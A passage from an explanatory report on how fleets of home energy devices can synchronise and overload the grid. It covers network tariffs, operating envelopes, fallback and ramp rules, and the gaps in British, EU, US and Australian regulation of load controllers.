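His reason is that the network charge doesn't change when everyone responds to it. Suppose it falls by 8 cents per kilowatt-hour at midnight. Before midnight, a battery owner saves money by waiting unless the wholesale price will rise by more than 8 cents. Price feedback might spread charging over several hours, but the drop in the network charge concentrates it at midnight again. If the fixed part of the price dominates, the street's peak is as high as if the wholesale price didn't respond at all.

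Studies he reviews provide independent support for this. Verzijlbergh and colleagues found that a network tariff with fixed cheap hours raised the peak on a Dutch cable by up to 69 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for charging that followed market prices alone. In a German simulation by Lersch and colleagues, a changing network charge raised transformer loading from 70 to 91 per cent of rated capacity. Winzer and Hensler-Ludwig tested a Swiss tariff that followed the forecast load on the grid and was meant to move demand away from busy hours. With the number of electric cars expected in 2050, it more than doubled the peak.

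The supplier Lichtblick, in *Dynamische Netzentgelte* (2026), argues that dynamic network charges are necessary. It cites German planning scenarios in which electric cars increase from 2.4 million to between 27.8 and 37.8 million by 2037. Without some local signal, their owners would have no financial reason to avoid charging when the network is full.

Eicke (2026), from the consultancy that Hirth runs, also recommends dynamic charges, but for large batteries. He says the charges give battery owners a good reason to avoid congestion when planning the next day, but cannot fix congestion that appears at short notice. This is compatible with Hirth's claim, because a few large batteries responding to a bottleneck on the main grid pose a different problem from 50 home batteries that all delay charging until the same midnight discount.

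The design of the charge matters most. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a separate price for each part of the local network spread car charging over several hours, while a single system price put all of it in the cheapest hour. The Utrecht trial, which based the charge on the transformer's load, reduced congestion slightly. Hirth accepts that congestion-based charges may be necessary where batteries or cars are concentrated. His objection is much stronger against a fixed timetable than against charges like these.

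Local charges are harder to run, however, because the network company has to measure or predict the load on each transformer. Two identical homes may also pay different prices if one is on a more heavily loaded transformer.

### Limits set by the local network

The network company can also limit power directly. In Australia, engineers call these limits *dynamic operating envelopes*. For each coming period, often five to thirty minutes long, the company calculates how much power each home may import and export. Within those limits, the home's controller can follow any price.

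On the earlier street of 100 homes, 50 cars with 11 kW chargers pushed demand to 628 kW at 4 a.m. If the transformer can carry 250 kW and the other load is 78 kW, the cars can share 172 kW, or 3.4 kW each. A car that needs 10 kWh would then take about three hours to charge instead of one, and would still be ready before most people leave for work.

On a real street, the limits have to protect the voltage as well as the transformer. A kilowatt used at the far end of a line lowers the voltage more than one used near the transformer, so a calculation that maximises total power would give the most distant homes the lowest limits. *Voltage Sensitivity-Based Fair Allocation of Operating Envelopes in Distribution Networks* (2026) is one attempt to share the capacity more fairly. Errors in the company's map of the network may also make the limits wrong.

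In 2023 the Australian Energy Market Operator published reports from a field project, EDGE, on dynamic operating envelopes, which are limits that a network company calculates and sends to homes. Field projects can show that a company is able to do this. Measuring the benefit is harder, because it requires a comparison with similar streets that have no limits, and enough flexible devices to cause an overload without them.

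Germany uses a simpler emergency limit. Network companies may reduce the power of heat pumps, car chargers and batteries to 4.2 kW when the local network is overloaded. On the example street, this would cut demand from 628 to 288 kW, which is still above 250 kW. Conzelmann and Bergner (2026) say the technical and organisational requirements are demanding and the standards still need work.

In a simulation of Germany by Lilienkamp and colleagues, local limits to protect transformers would shift up to 28.8 GW of charging in 2045, some of it to more expensive hours.

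These limits protect local transformers from overload, but they don't protect the grid's frequency. If every transformer has spare capacity at 3 a.m., a price drop can start millions of chargers at once without breaking any local limit.

### When contact is lost

A device needs a rule to follow when it cannot reach its platform. A British charger must be able to continue charging a car when it is disconnected, according to BSI's *Smart EV charging regulations requirements*. That protects the driver, but the charger also needs to follow a sensible schedule for the grid.

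If a platform fails at 6 p.m. and its 100,000 chargers respond by charging immediately, they add 700 MW during the evening peak. If they instead keep the last schedule they received, nothing changes that night. Once that schedule runs out, each charger could use a stored night-time schedule that starts at a random time within a window of several hours. The car might charge at a more expensive time, but it would be ready in the morning.

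A device with a dynamic limit also needs a stored default, because the last limit it received may no longer be safe. The IEEE 2030.5 standard lets a utility set this default in advance. A very low default protects the transformer but inconveniences the household. At 1.5 kW, for example, a car needs more than 13 hours to take 20 kWh.

Fallback rules can also synchronise devices. Britain's default settings avoid charging from 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays, so chargers whose default period begins at 10 p.m. will start together, apart from the random delay. Germany's 50.2 Hz safety setting was another such rule. Defaults therefore need to differ between devices, or at least take effect at different times.

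Some protection needs no communication. A device can be set not to reverse direction within a few minutes of its last change, whatever the platform commands, as many compressors already are. However, this would also block a genuine correction.

### Limits on how fast a fleet can move

A ramp limit restricts how fast a platform can change the total power of its devices. If the platform with 700 MW of chargers may change its load by only 50 MW a minute, it needs 14 minutes to start them all. This gives the grid operator time to notice a mistake and bring in reserves. ev.energy said it was working on controlled ramp rates for future British rules.

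TenneT's limit in the Netherlands was 20 per cent of an installation's capacity per minute. A percentage limit protects the grid less as fleets grow, because it would allow a 700 MW fleet to change its power by 140 MW a minute and a 7 GW fleet by 1.4 GW. A limit in megawatts avoids this, but ten platforms that each stay within it can still exceed a safe total if they all respond to the same price.

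The limit also needs to be separate from the software it restrains, because otherwise a single fault could both send the wrong command and switch off the limit. An independent server between the platform and the devices could enforce the limit, but that server could also fail. Delays stored in the devices avoid relying on another server, but they restrict each device rather than the fleet's exact total.

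### Variety, and a willingness to pay slightly more

Differences in equipment can keep devices out of step, as in the dispute about refrigerators. *The Contribution of Different Electric Vehicle Control Strategies to Dynamical Grid Stability* (2017) found a similar effect in simulated cars that responded to the grid frequency. When all the cars shared one threshold, they switched on and off together and the frequency oscillated. Randomly varying the thresholds removed the oscillation. Averaging the frequency reading smooths it but also delays the response, and in the simulations it could make the grid unstable even with averaging times of around 0.02 seconds.

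Giving households different tariffs can also help. In a German simulation by Stute and Kühnbach, households chose freely between hourly prices and a time-of-use tariff. The mixture limited synchronisation and so lowered the highest load on the grid. But overload hours rose from 2 to 111 a year, so the mixture did not protect every part of the network.

Having many vendors helps less if all their software minimises the same bill. Hein and colleagues found that the cars charged in the same quarter-hours even though electricity was cheap for several hours, because every optimiser ranked the prices in the same order.

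One remedy is for each controller to choose randomly among hours with similar prices. In the earlier car example, electricity cost 9 cents at 2 a.m., 8 cents at 3 a.m. and 10 cents at 4 a.m. If 100,000 cars each need 7 kWh and all charge at 3 a.m., each driver pays 56 cents and the total load is 700 MW. If each car instead picks one of the three hours at random, the peak falls by two-thirds, to about 233 MW, and drivers pay 63 cents on average, 7 cents more a night. A company that sells its software by promising the lowest bill has little reason to do this alone, because other companies' customers would get most of the benefit.

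Variety also means that grid operators have to work with more kinds of equipment, and an urgent correction may need ten separate updates instead of one.

### Staged release and joint testing

A company can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a few devices first and stopping if they behave strangely. If it starts with 1 per cent of the 100,000 chargers, an error that turns on every updated charger adds 7 MW instead of 700 MW. The company should choose chargers from many streets, since 1,000 in one town could still overload the local network.

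Staged release works for errors that appear quickly. The German 50.2 Hz setting would probably have passed every stage, because it had no effect until the frequency reached that level. Staged release also delays security updates, which leaves most devices exposed for longer.

Testing many controllers together on a simulated grid can reveal problems that no single device would show alone. Each vendor's real software would control part of the same simulated fleet, and the simulator would calculate the resulting price, frequency and voltages and send them back to the controllers. A useful test would include a sudden price drop, a lost connection, the end of a demand response event and an unusual frequency.

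Tests need to include the effect of the controllers' demand on prices. Software that behaves badly in a real market could pass a test with fixed prices, like most of the car simulations that Hirth reviewed, or one without a live price, like Elia's.

Joint testing would be expensive to organise. Competing vendors would have to provide their software, someone would have to repeat the tests after important updates, and a learning controller might behave differently a few months later. Passing also depends on which situations the engineers thought to include.

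### Fast response against safe response

Most of these safeguards make a fleet slower or less exact, and so less useful in an emergency. Suppose a 700 MW power station fails while all 100,000 chargers are running. The chargers could cover the whole loss by stopping immediately, but with a random delay of up to ten minutes they cover only 70 MW after the first minute, and the fast reserves have to cover the other 630 MW.

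Britain deals with this by exempting chargers from the delay when they respond to a demand response signal, according to ev.energy. The exemption keeps them useful in an emergency, but a mistaken or malicious command could still start or stop all of them at once.

A partial solution is to let devices stop quickly but start slowly. Most emergencies that a charger can help with are shortages, and in the simulation of the western United States, switching air conditioners off did much less harm than switching them on. However, a sudden loss of 700 MW of demand can disturb a grid that had no shortage. Rules could therefore let a platform stop, say, 200 MW at once but require it to stop the rest gradually. The operator would need other reserves for the remaining 500 MW.

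Chargers can also measure the frequency themselves and stop at different thresholds, without waiting for a central command. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 49.9 and 49.5 Hz, a quarter of the chargers stop when the frequency falls to 49.8 Hz, which removes 175 MW of demand within seconds. More stop only if the frequency keeps falling, so a small disturbance cannot trigger the whole fleet. But the aggregator can no longer promise an exact amount of power at an exact time, because the response depends on how many cars are charging and how far the frequency falls.

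## Who is answerable for the behaviour of the whole?

Suppose 100,000 British car chargers are set at the factory to start at 10 p.m. Each waits a random time first, as the law requires, but together they still add 700 MW of load to the grid within ten minutes. The sellers supplied compliant equipment, the owners accepted the schedule, and no company sent a command. If a transformer overheats that night, it is hard to name anyone who did something wrong.

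Laws on home energy devices mostly apply to one product, one company or one contract, while the harm comes from many devices acting together. The grid operator may not be able to see the devices, let alone control them. Britain, the European Union, the United States and Australia all have rules that deal with part of this problem, but some of the most relevant ones are still plans.

### Who has to register?

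Britain currently regulates chargers through product law. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, the seller must provide a signed statement that the charger complies and keep a register of the chargers it has sold in the past ten years. OPSS, the government's product safety office, enforces the rules. It can act against a seller whose chargers lack the random delay, but it has no grounds to act if 100,000 compliant chargers start together.

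Britain therefore plans to license companies as well. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) describes two roles. A *load controller* creates the signal that controls how a device runs, or changes that signal to alter its effect. A *flexibility service provider* has the contract with the customer. One company can be both. The licence would cover private electric cars and their chargers, electric heating and home batteries.

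The government intended to put the regulations before Parliament in autumn 2026 and open applications in March 2027. From March 2028, it would be an offence to do this work without a licence or an exemption. According to *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026), by the energy regulator Ofgem, a company will receive its licence automatically if Ofgem has not decided within nine months. This prevents the regulator's delays from forcing companies to stop serving customers, but a company could hold a licence before the regulator has finished checking it.

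In the EU, an aggregator must qualify before it can sell balancing power to a grid operator. The *Amended EB Regulation* (2025), a set of changes to the EU's balancing rules, keeps this requirement. ACER, the agency of European energy regulators, recommended the changes together with a new network code for demand response, but its recommendation is not law in itself.

In the United States, the federal energy regulator, FERC, issued Order 2222 in 2020. The order requires the regional operators of wholesale markets to admit groups of small devices with a combined capacity as low as 100 kW. The aggregator deals with the market and is responsible for the group's metering, dispatch and payments. State regulators are mainly responsible for overseeing programmes that utilities run for their own purposes, like the thermostat programme in Arizona.

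Australia's scheme is voluntary for both households and companies. AEMC's *Integrating price-responsive resources into the NEM* (2024) created a "dispatch mode", in which an aggregator can bid its customers' devices into the national market and receive instructions much as a power station does.

### What can the grid operator see?

The Australian rule is mainly an attempt to make these fleets visible to the grid operator, AEMO. AEMO's *IPRR staged implementation approach rule change request package* (2026) explains that the operator cannot directly see how most price-following devices respond, so it has to approximate their behaviour in its demand forecasts. If AEMO expects 300 MW of home batteries to discharge at a high price and 500 MW do, it has called on 200 MW of other supply that it doesn't need. With bids, AEMO would know beforehand how much power to expect at each price.

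The AEMC, which writes the market's rules, estimated that better integration of these devices could save 1.5 to 1.8 billion Australian dollars by 2050. But AEMO paused the project in April 2026 because the software was complicated and too many other market reforms were under way. On August 28, AEMO asked the AEMC to move the start of dispatch mode from May 2027 to November 2029 at the latest. Trials would begin in 2027 with small generators and batteries, and add more large fleets of home devices from 2028.

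Even a finished system might give AEMO only partial information. The Australian energy retailer AGL supported the aim in its *Response to Integrating price-responsive resources into the NEM rule change draft decision* (2024), but warned that the draft rule might not solve the problem without changes to dispatch mode. Bidding and following instructions also take effort, so the fleets that join may be those whose behaviour was already easiest to predict.

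British chargers must be able to measure their power every second and send the readings over a network. Those readings would be enough to show a surge as it happens, but the regulations don't require anyone to send them to the grid operator. The planned licence would require companies to give information to Ofgem and the government, which helps with supervision but doesn't provide a live view of the load.

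Under Order 2222, an American market operator treats an aggregation of devices as a market resource, while the local utility can review the individual devices before they join. That review could reveal that 50 batteries share one transformer, but it doesn't cover batteries that never enter the market.

### Who has to limit the group?

Britain's planned licence comes closest to a duty of this kind. It includes a *load control check*, which would require a company to consider what its instructions could do to the devices and to the wider electricity system. The company would have to use trusted data and look for irregularities. Before starting 100,000 chargers at once, it would presumably have to take into account the 700 MW they would add.

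Of the 25 organisations that commented on this condition, 14 supported the wording and six opposed it. Some objected that a company often cannot see the state of the network or what happens in other companies' systems. The government replied that the duty covers only foreseeable risks and reasonable precautions. That is fair to each company, but if ten companies each switch on 70 MW at midnight because the same tariff changes, each might pass the check even though together they add 700 MW.

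Precise limits on a whole fleet, such as a maximum ramp, would probably have to come from the technical codes for users of the grid. Licensed load controllers will have to follow these codes, but the government intends to leave the specific requirements to the bodies that maintain the codes. In August 2026 the government was still working out which parts needed to change. Companies complained that they were being asked to agree to obligations that nobody had drafted.

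The cyber security requirements depend on size, with a threshold of 300 MW, or about 43,000 chargers at 7 kW each. Newly licensed companies below that threshold will have 18 months from March 2028 to show that they meet the standard, so some may not do so until September 2029. Ofgem can allow more time.

The government may also exempt small companies from the licence. In a notice open for comment until September 7, 2026, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero considered thresholds between 1 and 35 MW. The highest would exempt a company with about 5,250 chargers. The department expects an incident at one such company to be local and short, but if ten companies of that size rented the same software, a single fault could affect 350 MW.

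All 5,250 chargers could also be in one town. The department acknowledges this risk and considered refusing the exemption to companies whose devices are close together, but decided the rule was too complicated for the first phase.

The EU's AI Act classifies software by its purpose. AI is high-risk if it is a *safety component* in the supply of electricity, and its developer then has duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027. The Act describes a safety component as something that directly protects infrastructure, people or property. AI that prevents a transformer from overloading might therefore qualify, while AI that schedules car charging for the cheapest hour probably would not, although it is more likely to cause an overload.

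American reliability standards apply to owners, operators and users of the *bulk power system*, which consists mainly of large power stations and transmission lines. The law behind them excludes equipment used in local distribution, which is what home devices connect to. A company could therefore control as much load as a large power station supplies without facing the same standards as the station's owner.

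### Who pays after a failure?

Charging a company for an imbalance is easier than charging it for damage. A 2019 EU directive makes aggregators financially responsible for the imbalances they cause. But ACER's text defines each imbalance over a whole settlement period, which the EU is standardising at 15 minutes, so an aggregator owes nothing for swings that cancel out within that period.

When a household has no aggregator, its electricity supplier normally pays for the unexpected load. The supplier is likely to recover the money from all its customers, including those whose devices did not contribute to that load.

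A street's transformer has no imbalance price. The network company replaces it when necessary and generally recovers the cost through everyone's network charges. German customers also paid for the 50.2 Hz retrofit of solar systems. It would have been difficult to charge the systems' owners, because they had followed the rules that caused the problem.

Australia has a payment scheme that rewards market participants for helping keep the frequency steady and charges those that disturb it. AEMO has asked to assess fleets in dispatch mode together, as part of a shared remainder, instead of individually. Others would then share the charges for a fleet that disturbs the frequency, so its operator would have less reason to improve it.

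Under the British plan, customers could take a complaint about their flexibility provider to the Energy Ombudsman, and Ofgem could, as a last resort, revoke the licence of a company that broke network security rules. Neither remedy would pay for a damaged transformer. One organisation worried that companies would be penalised when customers complained about unfamiliar features that the law requires, such as the random delay. Revoking a licence might leave hundreds of thousands of devices without a controller on the same day.

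### The controllers that nobody licenses

The British proposals explicitly leave out some controllers. The government sorts messages to devices into instructions, constraints and incentives. An instruction sets when a charger runs, and a constraint limits its power. An incentive, such as a list of tomorrow's prices, leaves the decision to the device, so it does not count as load control.

| Case | Would the company need a licence? |
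|---|---|
| An aggregator tells chargers to stop until midnight | Yes |
| An aggregator limits devices to 5 kW between 5 and 7 p.m. | Yes |
| A supplier publishes prices, and software inside the charger chooses the hours | No |
| A manufacturer's cloud software chooses the hours, only to lower the owner's bill | No, under a proposed exemption |
| The same manufacturer also sells flexibility to the grid operator | Yes |

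The fourth case matters most for group behaviour. A manufacturer could use its own servers to schedule 100,000 chargers for the same cheap hour without needing a licence, while an aggregator with 10,000 chargers would need one to sell their flexibility.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero justifies the exemption by saying that the licence is for companies that help to run the electricity system or trade in its markets, so there is less reason to supervise a company that only optimises a home. Although the purpose of the control is a sensible guide to who is providing a service to the grid, it is a poor guide to who could harm it, because the same load heats a transformer by the same amount whatever its purpose.

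But there were good reasons to narrow the licence. Of the 31 organisations that commented on the original definition of a load controller, 11 disagreed with it. Some feared that it would cover routine work such as adjusting heating to the weather, and that manufacturers would remove useful features to avoid needing a licence. Companies also need to know exactly which work requires a licence, since doing it without one would be a criminal offence.

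A size limit on the exemption would deal with the largest cases. For example, a manufacturer could lose the exemption once its servers controlled more than 300 MW, whatever the purpose. The limit would not cover the third case, where each device makes its own choice and no company controls the total, or a household that installs free software to follow a public price. For these, changing the tariff is probably the best remedy, because the supplier that sets a midnight discount is one of the few parties that can change what all the devices do.

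Rules elsewhere also fail to cover the same home optimiser directly. In Australia, nobody has to put it into dispatch mode. In the US, Order 2222 does not apply to it because it sells nothing in a wholesale market. In the EU, its effect appears only as part of the supplier's imbalance.

### Consent, override and data

Closing these gaps would give companies and grid operators more information about private homes, and perhaps more power over them. Tammy Nemeth, an energy analyst who opposes virtual power plants, argues in an opinion article that the programmes are less voluntary than they appear, because families with high bills feel pressure to join and may not understand what they are giving up. She expects incentives to turn into defaults and then into requirements in building codes or subsidy rules, as she says happened with smart meters. She also worries that an operator could drain a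 home battery during a cold, windless week, when the family needs it most.

She offers no example of a voluntary virtual power plant that later became compulsory, but one charger maker's website shows why defaults deserve attention. myenergi's *Smart charge point regulations explained* tells customers that their device "will be enrolled" in a partner company's demand response services "in accordance with" the 2021 regulations. Those regulations require a charger to be able to provide such services, but they don't require the owner to take part, and they give the owner the right to override.

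Britain also plans to require new electric heating appliances to have smart functions from the end of 2027. Households would then find it hard to avoid buying a device that a company could control, but they could still choose whether to let a company control it. Nemeth would probably see the requirement as the first step towards compulsion. The same smart functions also let a household use a cheap tariff without an aggregator.

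Companies that run these programmes say that the changes are small, that customers get something in return and that they can opt out. myenergi describes a temporary pause in charging when demand is extremely high, which helps prevent blackouts. It also accepts that the industry has a lot to explain before drivers will happily hand over some control. Californian households have used the opt-out, but it protects only people who notice the event and know they can refuse.

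The planned British licence would strengthen consent. Providers would have to recommend only suitable services, keep exit fees proportionate, and explain the charges, the length of the contract and how to leave. Ofgem's guidance for companies, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Load Control Licence*, also covers complaints and support for vulnerable customers. These protections would not apply to customers whose manufacturer had the exemption, and customers of small providers might lose them too.

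The right to override can conflict with safety. British chargers must already refuse an override that would put someone's health or safety at risk, but this rule protects people near the charger, not the grid. An owner may also cancel the random delay before any charging session. If a few owners do this, it makes no difference to the grid, but an app that encouraged everyone to do it would bring back the sudden step in load that the delay is meant to prevent.

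Nemeth's concern about data is harder to answer with an opt-out. A charger's second-by-second readings show when a car is at home and, over time, when its owner usually leaves. The grid operator rarely needs that much detail, so an aggregator could usually send it only the total for a district or a transformer, which would show a surge without identifying a household. The aggregator would still hold the individual readings, and households would have to trust it not to use them for anything else.
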